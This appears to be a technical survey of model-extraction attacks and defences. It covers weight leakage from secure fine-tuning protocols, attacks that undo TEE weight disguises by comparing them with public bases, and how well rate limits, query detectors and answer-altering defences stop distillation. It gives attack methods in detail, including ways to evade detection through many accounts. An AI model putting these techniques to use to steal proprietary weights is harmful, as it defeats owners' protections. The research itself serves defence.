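Hidden representations reveal so much because they are long. Even with one vector per sentence, the customer gets 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 numbers from 32 sentences, compared with 64 logits. The logits alone hardly helped, and on RTE the copies were worse than the model the customer trained by itself. Adding 512 sentences brings the number of logits on SST-2 to 1,088, still far too few to determine 131,072 weights, but the customer only needs an adapter that gives similar answers. SecP-Tuning leaked least because its logits come from trial variations of the adapter.

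A provider might notice that a step contained 544 sentences instead of 32 and limit the number allowed per step. The customer could probably then spread the extra sentences over many steps.

An agreement of 99.2% is less impressive when a model trained without the protocol already reaches 90.6%. Accuracy is a better measure of what the customer gains. On SST-2, the customer's own model was 86.4% accurate, the provider's adapter 90.4% and the copy made from SAP's hidden representations 90.6%. On RTE, the harder task, the corresponding figures were 65.1%, 76.8% and 74.8%. The copy therefore improved on the customer's own model by about four points on SST-2 and ten on RTE.

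Those gains depend on the provider having already trained the adapter on thousands of other examples. If the adapter had started from scratch, everything it learned about the task would have come from the customer, who could have trained an equally good one alone. The parties might then agree that the customer owns the result. *PISA* considers a similar case, where a data holder builds its own model on outside computers and wants to protect both the data and the model.

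### Why the security proofs still hold

A security proof for such a protocol shows that each party learns only what the protocol allows. The customer in this attack uses only values it is allowed to see, so the proof remains correct even though those values are enough to copy the adapter.

SecP-Tuning's proof covers an attacker who controls one of the two servers, but not a customer who studies the logits. PrivTuner has only an informal security analysis. Shen and colleagues wanted to hide most of the model's weights from the customer, but they tested only attacks on the customer's text. The final version of their work, *SAP* (2025), considers snooping only by the provider.

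*Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol that hides the weights from the customer and the data from the provider, and uses it to train image classifiers. The customer still sees the predictions for its own examples, and the paper explicitly excludes attacks based on predictions alone.

Gradients, which show how the loss would change with each value, can also leak a model. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, studied a system where clients train the lower layers and receive gradients from a server that holds the upper ones. Malicious clients used the gradients to copy an image classifier with five layers on the server, and the copy was less than two points less accurate than the original.

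### How VeilTune trains on secret numbers

In the VeilTune experiments, the lower 16 blocks of RoBERTa-large contain no adapter, so the customer runs them on its own machine. It then splits the resulting vectors into shares, and the provider does the same with the adapter. The two parties jointly run the upper eight blocks, the backpropagation and the weight update on these shares. They then reconstruct the finished adapter for the provider alone.

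Multiplying a secret by the public weights takes no messages, but multiplying two secrets takes help from a dealer, a third party that supplies random numbers in advance. Suppose the parties hold shares of x = 7 and y = 5. The dealer picks a = 3 and b = 9, computes c = ab = 27, and gives each party a share of all three. The parties then reveal x − a = 4 and y − b = −4 to each other. Since

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

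they can compute shares of 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35 without learning x or y. The revealed differences look random to anyone who doesn't know a and b. The dealer does know them, so it must not collude with either party.

Because the base is public, matrix multiplications account for only 9% of the traffic in a training step built from standard MPC operations. Nearly all the rest comes from non-linear functions, which the parties have to break down into many multiplications and comparisons.

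VeilTune reduces this work by skipping padding. Programs normally pad the sentences in a batch to the same length, so sentences of 5, 9 and 20 tokens take up 60 positions. VeilTune processes only the 34 real tokens. This cuts the traffic of an SST-2 step, excluding the weight update, from 42.0 to 22.6 gigabytes. However, both parties must know the sentence lengths.

Accuracy is the other difficulty. Training produces much larger and much smaller numbers than ordinary use of a model, and standard MPC approximations fail on them. For example, the usual method for 1/√v is accurate only when v is between about 0.1 and 100. VeilTune writes v as u × 2^e, with u between 0.5 and 1. For v = 800, u is 0.78125 and e is 10, so the parties only need to approximate 1/√0.78125 (about 1.131) and divide by 2^5 to get 0.0354. The parties do all of this on shares, so neither learns v. With the standard approximations,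 the error in the adapter's gradient was hundreds of millions of times the size of the gradient.

Some errors remain because MPC represents fractions as large whole numbers. After each multiplication, both parties trim their shares to restore the scale, and occasionally this produces a wildly wrong result. One such error can ruin the training, because the optimiser carries it into later steps. VeilTune therefore checks whether any entry of the gradient exceeds 10, and stores the answer as a secret bit s, which is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it isn't. The update is

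new value = old value + s × (proposed value − old value)

so a bad step changes nothing, and neither party finds out that it was bad. VeilTune skipped about 10% of the steps on SST-2, 40% on AG News and RTE, and half on Yelp, where the texts are longest. When Xie and colleagues kept the bad steps in one RTE run, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, little better than guessing.

### Accuracy and cost

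VeilTune came within 0.3 to 1.7 points of the same training without encryption. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to skipped steps, but they report that skipping the same steps in ordinary training changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Most of the loss on Yelp and RTE must therefore have some other cause, such as rounding or chance.

The table compares VeilTune with SecP-Tuning and with fine-tuning all the weights in MPC. The figures for the other two methods come from SecP-Tuning's own tests on different hardware.

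| Method | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 time | SST-2 traffic | AG News accuracy | AG News time | AG News traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeilTune | 86.4% | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB | 87.0% | 6.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| SecP-Tuning | 88.1% | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB | 81.3% | 10.4 hours | 19.7 TB |
| All weights in MPC | 85.4% | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB | 86.4% | 75.4 hours | 121.3 TB |

On SST-2, VeilTune was 3.5 times as fast as SecP-Tuning and used 3.6 times less traffic. On AG News, which has longer texts, it was only about 1.7 times as fast and used about 1.8 times less traffic. VeilTune saves time even though it runs backpropagation, because it needs at most 150 steps, while SecP-Tuning tests 20 variations per step for up to 400 steps.

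VeilTune's average accuracy over the four tasks was 5.3 points higher than SecP-Tuning's, but only part of that gap comes from backpropagation. In unencrypted tests, training the same adapter with SecP-Tuning's search method instead of backpropagation lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. SecP-Tuning also simplifies the attention layers to save time. On Yelp, VeilTune reached 90.3% accuracy. *SecP-Tuning* reports 91.5% for its search method with normal attention and 85.2% with the simplified version.

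On SST-2, each party exchanges 3.9 terabytes to train on only 32 sentences, and the dealer's random numbers add about a quarter to that. The times above assume a fast local network. At 200 megabits per second with a 40-millisecond delay, an SST-2 run would take 27.7 hours and a Yelp run more than five days. Protected hardware could avoid much of this traffic, but the parties would have to trust the chip.

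RoBERTa-large has only 355 million parameters, far fewer than the open models behind current commercial products. The four tasks also need unusually little computation, because the model fills in one blank per text and chooses among two or four answers. A model that writes text has to score its whole vocabulary at every position, so training one this way would probably take much more computation, even at the same size.

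### Assumptions and remaining risks

Xie and colleagues prove that the customer learns nothing about the adapter during training. The provider learns the length of each example, the position of the blank, and whatever can be inferred from the finished adapter. The proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that nobody gets information through side channels.

Real customers may cheat. *Muse*, a paper on protocols for querying a model in secret, describes an attack in which clients break the protocol's rules and learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack using the model's ordinary answers. That attack may not work against VeilTune, because its customer receives no output, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

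The finished adapter could also expose the customer's data, because the provider can compare it with the base to test which texts it was trained on. The proof allows this leak, just as the earlier protocols let the customer see logits. SecP-Tuning's original design is safer in this respect, because the provider never receives the tuned vectors. Differential privacy would reduce the risk in VeilTune but would probably lower accuracy.

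VeilTune doesn't protect the provider once the model is in service. A customer who supplies training data will often want to use the finished model. If the service returns full logits, the customer can send it the same 544 sentences and fit an adapter to the logits, which is nearly what the attack on PrivTuner did with the last training step. VeilTune is therefore worth its overhead to the provider mainly if the service reveals much less than logits, or if the customer can never query the finished model.

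## Can protected hardware hide the private part?

Protected hardware can hide a private part that fits inside it, such as an adapter on an unchanged public base. It works much less well when the owner has changed all the weights and has to keep most of them outside the hardware in disguised form. By September 2026, researchers had broken nearly every fast disguise they had tested, usually by comparing the disguised weights with the public base. Running the whole model in protected hardware avoids this problem, but the processors that can do it quickly are mostly in data centres.

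### Why owners split a model

Companies sometimes install a private model on hardware a customer controls, such as a phone, a car or a bank's own server. The customer may need fast answers without a network, or may not want to send its data elsewhere. But someone who controls the machine can read its memory and copy the weights, unless a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects them.

The simplest solution is to put the whole model in the TEE, but this is slow. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed separating private weights from public ones before training, measured the slowdown on a desktop computer with SGX, a TEE in some Intel processors. The image classifier ResNet-18 processed 7.7 pictures a second in the TEE and 289 on an unprotected graphics processor. VGG16, a larger classifier, processed 1.6 in the TEE and 103 outside it. In the TEE, both were too slow for live video, which needs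 about 30 pictures a second.

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. Owners therefore keep the small steps in the TEE and send the multiplications to the graphics processor, where the customer can watch. The TEE also has to hide the vectors it sends, because they could reveal the private weights that produced them. For an input x and a matrix W, it adds random noise r, receives (x + r)W and removes the effect of the noise:

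(x + r)W − rW = xW

The TEE can also check the returned product with little computation. It stores Ws for a secret random vector s, then checks that the returned product times s equals (x + r) times Ws. But computing rW takes as much work as computing xW, so designers usually prepare it in advance. One of the later attacks exploits a shortcut in how they do this.

### Why hiding some of the weights is not enough

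Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs and tested one from each of five types. In each test, the owner had fine-tuned a public image classifier and then chosen which weights to hide. The attacker started with the public classifier, replaced its weights with the private ones wherever those were exposed, and briefly trained the result on the target's labels, using less than 1% as many images as the owner had trained on.

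The table shows the accuracy of the copies when the target was a ResNet-18. The last column averages over 12 targets and compares each copy with one made by an attacker who saw no private weights. TEESlice is Zhang and colleagues' own design.

| Design | What the TEE hides | Accuracy, 10 kinds of object | Accuracy, 100 kinds of object | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% | 4.28 |
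| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers (the rest are rescaled) | 92.6% | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps (other layers are disguised) | 91.6% | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | All private weights, on a public base | 31.4% | 10.9% | 1.23 |
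| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 19.9% | 15.4% | 1.00 |

The first five designs gave little protection because fine-tuned weights stay close to the base model's, which makes the public weights good substitutes for the hidden ones. When only the last layer is hidden, the attacker can compute the exact vectors that enter it. If the device returned probabilities, the algebra that recovers an output layer on a frozen base should therefore work here too, even after full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues assumed that devices return only labels, as all 24 of the popular phone apps they checked did.

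Hiding more layers helps, but the owner can't easily tell how many are enough. To make the copies no better than those of a fully hidden model, four of the designs had to put an average of 82% to 95% of the arithmetic in the TEE. The amount needed also varied by task. For the classifier AlexNet, hiding the layers nearest the output, with 39% of the arithmetic, was enough on two tasks, but the other two required putting the whole network in the TEE.

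The ratios in the table also depend on how few labels the attacker had. In these two tasks, 1% of the owner's training set is 500 pictures. Raj and Varma's attacker, with 5,000 labels and a stronger base, reached 94% agreement on animals and vehicles without seeing any private weights. Hiding every weight therefore forces the attacker to collect more answers, but it doesn't hold a copy to 20% accuracy. Collecting those answers may not be hard on a device that the customer owns.

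### Keeping the private weights separate

TEESlice connects the layers of the unchanged public network with small private pieces. Training starts with many pieces and removes the least important ones in rounds, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. The remaining pieces needed about 5% as much arithmetic as the ordinary model. The loss of accuracy was usually small, although the accuracy of the ResNet-18 target model for 100 kinds of object fell from 79.9% to 76.8%.

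The graphics processor handles only public weights and noisy vectors, so the customer should learn nothing private from it. TEESlice's average of 1.23 in the table is slightly above the ideal, but this may reflect the network the attacker used for the copy. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries, they found no significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model. The attacker could also tell more easily which pictures the owner had trained on with the other designs than with TEESlice, where the attacker did no better than guessing.

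TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, fast enough for live video but slower than an unprotected graphics processor. Work on the graphics processor took only 3% of the running time. The private pieces took 40%, moving data took 36%, and the public network's non-linear steps, which also ran in the TEE, took 21%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting large language models in the same way, with LoRA adapters as the private pieces. Cai and colleagues warned that moving data between the two processors could slow such a design. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the delays are excessive when every adapter is in the TEE. AegisGuard therefore hides only the adapters it rates as most sensitive to theft and moves the rest to the graphics processor. This makes the model faster, but the owner again has to judge which private weights are safe to expose, and the earlier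 designs did that badly.

### Why a public base undoes a disguise

An owner who has fine-tuned every weight has no purely public part to send outside the TEE. Many designs therefore disguise the private matrices and keep the key to the disguise in the TEE. TransLinkGuard, for example, puts the columns of each matrix in a secret order, so the graphics processor returns its results in the wrong order and the TEE rearranges them. Other designs multiply each column by a secret number, which the TEE divides out of the results. Rearranging and dividing both take very little computation.

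The disguised weights are easy to recognise next to the originals, even though they look useless on their own. Suppose a public matrix has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (4.0, −2.9). The owner swaps the two columns, then doubles the new first column and halves the second, so the customer sees (8.0, −5.8) and (1.55, 2.0). Neither column appears in the base, but if each is drawn as an arrow, swapping, doubling and halving don't change its direction. The first still points almost exactly the same way as (4, −3), and the second the same way as (3, 4).

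Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that real models have the same weakness. They measured the difference in direction between columns, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means at right angles. A fine-tuned column differed from its own original by 0.0006 on average and from the next most similar column in the base by 0.80, so an attacker will hardly ever match a column to the wrong original.

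Wang and colleagues tested five disguises on four models, the largest being GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker knew the base and had labels for less than 1% of the training set. For the models where they report these figures, the attack returned at least 99.98% of the columns to their original positions and recovered their lengths to within 2%. With BERT fine-tuned for SST-2 and disguised by TransLinkGuard, the attacker's copy was 91.7% accurate. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.9%, and one with no private weights reached 55.3%. Training a copy directly from the disguised weights, without comparing them with the base, gave 50.9%, close to guessing.

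The designers had thought their disguises were safe because they had tested them against attackers who tried to use the disguised weights unchanged. They wrongly assumed that hiding the order and size of the columns would hide the matrix.

The results were similar when the owner had fine-tuned with rank-16 LoRA. One of the five schemes, TSQP, tries to prevent the comparison by training the private weights to differ from the base's. It did only slightly better than the others, because the weights can't differ much without the model losing what it learned in pre-training. Wang and colleagues accept that the older disguises may still protect a model trained from scratch, since an attacker would have no public base to compare it with.

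### Noise that the TEE uses again

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a known base. It exploits the noise that a TEE adds to the vectors it sends out. To avoid computing rW for every input, a TEE can store a few secret noise vectors and their products with W, then combine them in random proportions each time. Designers had treated these combinations as if they were fresh noise.

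A small example shows why it isn't. Suppose the TEE stores only the noise vector (1, 2). It hides a vector (a, b) by adding a random multiple c of the stored one, so the customer sees (a + c, b + 2c). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives

2(a + c) − (b + 2c) = 2a − b

and the noise has disappeared. In the same way, ten stored vectors can cover at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions of a typical hidden representation. Someone who records enough traffic can work out which dimensions those are and read the true values in all the others.

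Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secret column orders in a system like TransLinkGuard, which let them recover the protected weights. A layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes, so its 32 layers would take a little over three hours one after another. They report that the attack also works at the scale of 405-billion-parameter models. A related attack defeated the tamper-detection checks in SOTER and TSQP, because the test inputs were also combinations of a few stored vectors.

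Fresh noise would stop these attacks, but the TEE would then have to load the whole weight matrix and do the multiplication the design was meant to avoid. An owner could instead prepare a large stock of noise vectors and use each one once, until the stock runs out. Designs like TEESlice could have the same problem if they reused noise, even though their exposed weights are public. A customer could then learn much of the hidden representations, and Xie and colleagues showed how much those reveal about an adapter.

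### One mask shared by every column

Wang and colleagues had meanwhile proposed a stronger disguise, called ArrowCloak. It adds a secret vector v, the mask, to every column in different amounts, so that the columns no longer point in their original directions. A private column w becomes

w′ = pw + qv

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. The columns then go into a secret order as before. For an input x, the TEE recovers the true result from

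xw = (xw′ − q(xv)) / p

It needs to compute xv only once for the whole matrix, which is why the method is cheap.

ArrowCloak stopped the attack from *Game of Arrows* almost completely. The attacker's copies were on average 1.10 times as accurate as those of an attacker with no private weights, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier disguise. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds with the whole model in SGX and 4.3 seconds with the weights exposed.

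Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it in August 2026, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The mask hides each column well on its own, but all the columns contain some amount of the same vector v, which makes v the strongest pattern in the matrix as a whole. An attacker can find v, remove it, and compare what is left of each column with the base. Columns in BERT-base have at least 768 numbers, so removing one direction leaves hundreds for the comparison.

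The attack needed one disguised copy of the weights and the base model, which in the main tests was the exact public checkpoint. It used no queries or training data. Across six targets, it put 99.92% to 100% of the columns in the right place. Three reconstructed classifiers agreed with their targets on 94.4%, 97.9% and 99.5% of test inputs. On BERT, the attack took about 12 seconds. Two targets were LoRA versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, one for emoji and one for jewellery. The recovered emoji model drew the same main subjects as the original, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed.

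Wang and colleagues had also given a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security, based on Learning with Errors (LWE). This is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, and some modern encryption depends on it being hard. To prove that ArrowCloak is equally hard to break, they needed to show that anyone who can break it can also solve LWE. They showed only that the relation between the disguised and public weights can be written in a form that looks like LWE, which is also true of many easy problems. The other paper to criticise this argument, *MOSAIC* by Chiang and colleagues, had appeared on 31 July 2026.

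In the argument, the changes from fine-tuning also served as the random errors, and Wang and colleagues had checked that these changes followed a bell curve. Liu and colleagues found that they did in every layer of BERT but in only one of 48 layers in an image classifier. They then built an artificial target whose changes did follow a bell curve, and still recovered 99.9% of the column positions.

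An owner could use several masks instead of one. The number of independent masks is the rank, as with LoRA, and each one adds to the TEE's work. Liu and colleagues tested this with BERT on SST-2. The last column of the table gives the arithmetic needed to remove the masks, as a share of the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications in the TEE.

| Number of masks | Copy's agreement with the target | Extra work for the TEE |
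|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

SST-2 has two possible answers, so 48.1% agreement is no better than chance. But at that point the TEE does as much arithmetic as if the owner had never used the graphics processor, though the running times could differ. At 512 masks, the attack still found nearly all the column positions but could no longer separate the private weights from the masks.

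### What disguise can secure

Designers had been adding new disguises as attackers broke the old ones. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that most of the fast ones are versions of a single formula:

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

Here S changes a small share of the entries, L is a low-rank mask, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. Any other combination of these steps can be written with the same formula. For example, two reorderings in a row amount to a single reordering, and two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask. An attack on the general formula therefore covers every scheme of this kind, however many steps it has.

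Zhou and colleagues built such an attack and tested it on five published schemes and on all four steps combined. The targets were based on BERT, an image classifier and two small Qwen2.5 language models. The copies' average accuracy was between 90.0% and 90.6%, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% with the undisguised weights and 62.5% with no private weights. One of the broken schemes was LoRO. Xiong et al. (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that it resisted model stealing and took only 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for a model running in a TEE.

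The attacker needed the public base, labels for up to 1% of the training data, and at least four disguised versions of the same weights. The extra versions were available because many designs change their secrets regularly, so that an attacker can't learn more by watching for longer. But each change also shows the customer the same private matrix in a new disguise. The versions share that matrix, much as Horwitz and colleagues' LoRA versions shared a hidden base. The attack uses what the versions share to remove the low-rank mask, then uses the public base to recover the order of the columns and their approximate size.

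Zhou and colleagues also proposed two new kinds of step. The first mixes each column with another, and the second does the same to the rows, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single original column. Against this disguise, the copies' average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about the same as with no private weights. The disguise was about as fast as ArrowCloak. In the same prototype, one block of BERT took 0.90 seconds, compared with 0.92 for ArrowCloak.

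That result is weak evidence of security, because Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the new disguise. ArrowCloak had also held up well against the attack it was designed to stop. In two of the nine cases, the copy was much worse than one made without any private weights, which suggests the attack had gone wrong and that starting from the public base would have worked better. In another case, on SST-2, the copy reached 66.9%, against 51.2% without private weights. Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim the disguise is secure against all attacks.

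Other designers continue to propose new schemes. *MirageNet* (2026) makes the usual argument that even an attacker who can see everything on the graphics processor has to fall back on copying the model from its answers. Designers of several broken schemes had argued much the same. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe existing disguises as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and propose a scheme meant to be both secure and fast.

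Disguising the exposed weights securely is hard, because a disguise that is quick to undo needs a simple structure, and attackers have found that structure each time. An older scheme, GroupCover, hides the directions of columns by mixing whole groups of them together, but Wang, Dong and colleagues did not test it because it needs much more computation in the TEE. An owner with an adapter on an unchanged base can avoid this trade-off, since the exposed weights need no disguise.

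### Running the whole model in protected hardware

If the whole model runs in protected hardware, the customer has no weights to compare with the base. Older processors are slow at this, as the figures for SGX show, and have little protected memory. Newer TEEs protect a complete virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues note that Intel's TDX allows up to a terabyte of encrypted memory, which is enough for many large models. But the model still runs on an ordinary processor, which is much slower than a graphics processor.

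Confidential computing on graphics processors removes that limitation. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, where it works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The graphics processor can then hold the true weights, so the owner doesn't need to split or disguise them. The system has to encrypt data that moves between the two processors, but the weights need to cross only once, when the model loads, and the prompts and answers that follow are tiny by comparison. The slowdown should therefore be far smaller than with SGX, although the system must also protect traffic between graphics processors when a model runs on several of them.

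Availability is a bigger obstacle. According to Liu and colleagues, mature support is still largely limited to recent Nvidia server chips. A company can use these in the cloud or install them in a customer's data centre, but they don't help protect a model on a phone or in a car. Splitting and disguise are mainly for owners who must support existing devices.

Some researchers are trying to bring whole-model protection to phones. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs the language model inside TrustZone, the TEE on Arm chips. The design had to deal with a conflict between speed and memory, because keeping the weights in protected memory all the time makes answers faster but uses a lot of the phone's memory. *ASGARD* extends a TEE on existing Arm chips to include the chip's built-in accelerator, with almost no reported loss of speed. If this works for large language models, owners of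 phone apps would have much less reason to disguise their weights.

Whole-model protection still depends on the chip keeping its contents secret. Nearly all the attacks in this section assume that the TEE itself is perfect. Zhang and colleagues, Saini and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all exclude side channels, so their results don't show how well a TEE resists them. Side channels are a real risk because the attacker may own the machine and have unlimited time with it. *Amulet* (2025), another design for protecting models on devices, cites an attack called HyperTheft that uses patterns in a TEE's encrypted data to steal model weights. For instance, if the same value always produces the same encrypted result in the same place, an observer can tell when the value repeats without being able to read it.

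Wang, Dong and colleagues reply that owners can reduce such leaks by randomising how a program uses memory, and that this works alongside ArrowCloak. The randomising would slow the model down. Confidential computing on a graphics processor is still vulnerable to these leaks because it also relies on the main processor's TEE, where a leak could expose the model as it loads.

A public base makes a partial leak more serious because an attacker could fill in the missing bits from the base, as in Al Rafi and colleagues' attack on ordinary hardware. A separate adapter has no public version, so a side channel would have to reveal much more of each private weight.

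## What can limits on answers, monitoring and storage security achieve?

Hiding output scores blocks the attacks that solve for private weights, but no defence tested so far reliably stops a customer from training a copy on the model's written answers. Most defences work against only some attacks, and an attacker can weaken several of them by spreading queries over many accounts or sessions. Stored adapters need separate protection, because a file of a few megabytes can get past limits on outgoing data that were set to stop the theft of a whole model.

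### Hiding or rounding the scores

If a service returns only labels or text, attackers don't get the numbers they need for algebraic attacks. They also can't compare logits, as Yao and colleagues did to identify an adapter's type. However, customers lose scores that some of them rely on, such as an insurer that sends a claim to a human whenever the model's confidence is below 90%.

Rounding keeps the scores useful but protects the owner mainly when the model is confident. With two possible answers, the attacker's equation uses log(p / (1 − p)). If the true probability is 0.881 and the service reports 0.88, this value changes only from 2.00 to 1.99. If the true probability is 0.996 and the service reports 1.00, the value becomes infinite and the equation is useless. An attacker can discard the confident answers, send more queries and use least squares to average out the rounding errors. This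 would probably recover a frozen output layer approximately.

An attacker who gets no scores at all can still train a copy on labels, though the copy is often less accurate.

### A common test of six attacks

Studies of text-only services used to be hard to compare because each used its own models, questions and number of queries. In October 2026, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared six attacks under the same conditions and tested ten defences against up to three of them. The attacker saw only text and usually sent 1,000 queries. Each copy was a rank-16 LoRA adapter on a model smaller than the target.

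The table shows the attacks without any defence. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the copies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is an average over six standard tests. Similarity measures how closely the copy's written answers match the target's. A score of 1 means they are identical, and a score of about 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated sentences.

| Attack | How the attacker makes the copy | Accuracy | Similarity |
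|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on the target's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Asks in fixed formats and keeps only the final answer | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Asks follow-up questions based on earlier answers | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Uses the target's answers to rank the copy's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| SODA | Trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
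| GAD | Trains the copy to fool a model that tells the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching produced one of the most accurate copies, but that copy's answers were the least similar to the target's. A defence that makes a copy's answers differ from the target's may therefore not make the copy less capable.

These results may not hold for private fine-tuned models, because the targets were general chat models and no copy shared its target's exact base. Most of the copies' accuracy may also come from their starting model. SeqKD's copy scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The results tables omit the starting model's own score, so they don't show how much the target's answers added.

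### Limits on the number of queries

Rate limits work best against attacks that need millions of queries. At 1,000 queries a day, the 20 million that Carlini and colleagues needed to attack one small OpenAI model would take 55 years. The 769 queries that recovered a frozen BERT-base output layer would take less than a day, and a limit low enough to prevent that would hinder most business customers.

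For an attacker who trains a copy, the value of extra queries depends on how much the copy still has to learn. Extra queries hardly changed SeqKD's copy, but they helped more with a specialised target. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) trained a copy on GPT-4.1's answers to medical questions. The copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 62.3% at 500 queries to 68.5% at 1,000, so halving the attacker's queries would have lowered agreement by about six percentage points.

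Attackers can get around a limit on answers by opening more accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of large distillation campaigns that used many accounts to copy a few valuable skills, including reasoning and coding. Limits should work better for an owner that sells only to businesses it has checked.

### Detecting suspicious queries

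Query detectors compare a customer's recent queries with ordinary traffic. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested three detectors, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, on batches of 50 queries.

The detectors MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from the QEDKS attack, and PRADA flagged none. QEDKS expanded three starting questions into 498 templated questions and 499 follow-ups, which gave its traffic an unusual pattern. Against SeqKD, MMD flagged nothing, while PRADA and SEAT each flagged one of 20 batches. SeqKD's queries came from a pool that was 80% real people's chatbot prompts, so they looked much like ordinary use.

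PRADA also wrongly flagged one of four honest batches, and the other two detectors flagged none. Four batches are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of all honest batches would still have a 41% chance of flagging none of the four. In a real service, each false alarm could mean blocking or slowing down a paying customer.

As Atli and colleagues argued for image classifiers, an attacker who knows the target's task can probably avoid such patterns by sending realistic queries.

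### Answers that are harder to learn from

Some defences change the target's answers so that they make poor training material. The benchmark tested three, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and copies that started from Qwen2.5-7B. ADS steers the target towards words that make a student model learn worse, DOGe retrains the target's last layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. The table shows the copies' accuracy.

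| Attack | Original answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

ADS lowered the accuracy of QEDKS's copy by 3.5 points. No other change was larger than 1.1 points, and two were small gains in accuracy. Two undefended SeqKD copies of the Llama target scored 61.1% and 58.3% in the benchmark, so differences of a point or so could easily be chance.

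SeqKD and SODA may also have trained their copies too little to be a fair test. With the benchmark's listed settings, SeqKD updated its copy about 31 times, while QEDKS made 125 updates at ten times the learning rate. If a copy improves little when trained on good answers, making those answers worse can't reduce its performance much. The QEDKS result is probably a better guide to what a determined attacker would face.

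The benchmark didn't measure whether the altered answers were worse for honest users. In Dai and Dong's experiments, an older method that adds errors to the target's outputs lowered honest users' accuracy by 2.1%. It even raised the copy's agreement with the target from 28.4% to 33.7% on one set of financial questions.

### Sharing randomness between accounts

Diao and colleagues try to hinder attackers who use many accounts without changing the quality of anyone's answers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. Their method, LADS, groups questions by meaning and sets the seed from the group and the number of questions the account has already asked in that group.

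If 50 accounts each ask their first question about adding fractions, all 50 questions get the same seed, so similar wordings tend to produce similar answers. An account's second question about fractions gets a new seed and an independent answer. An ordinary customer with one account therefore notices no difference, but an attacker using many accounts collects many near-duplicate answers.

When an attacker uses K accounts to send T queries each, the error from limited training data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest case, where there are no prompts and every account gets the same sequence of outputs, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so the bound on the error is about seven times as large for 50 accounts. When users send prompts, this protection weakens as the attacker's questions spread over more groups.

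Diao and colleagues tested LADS with a large Qwen3.5 model as the target. The table shows each copy's score before training, after training on ordinary answers and after training on answers produced with LADS. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. (The paper's text gives smaller gains under LADS on GSM8K than its table does. These figures follow the table.)

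| Test | Copy's starting model | Before training | Ordinary answers | Answers with LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

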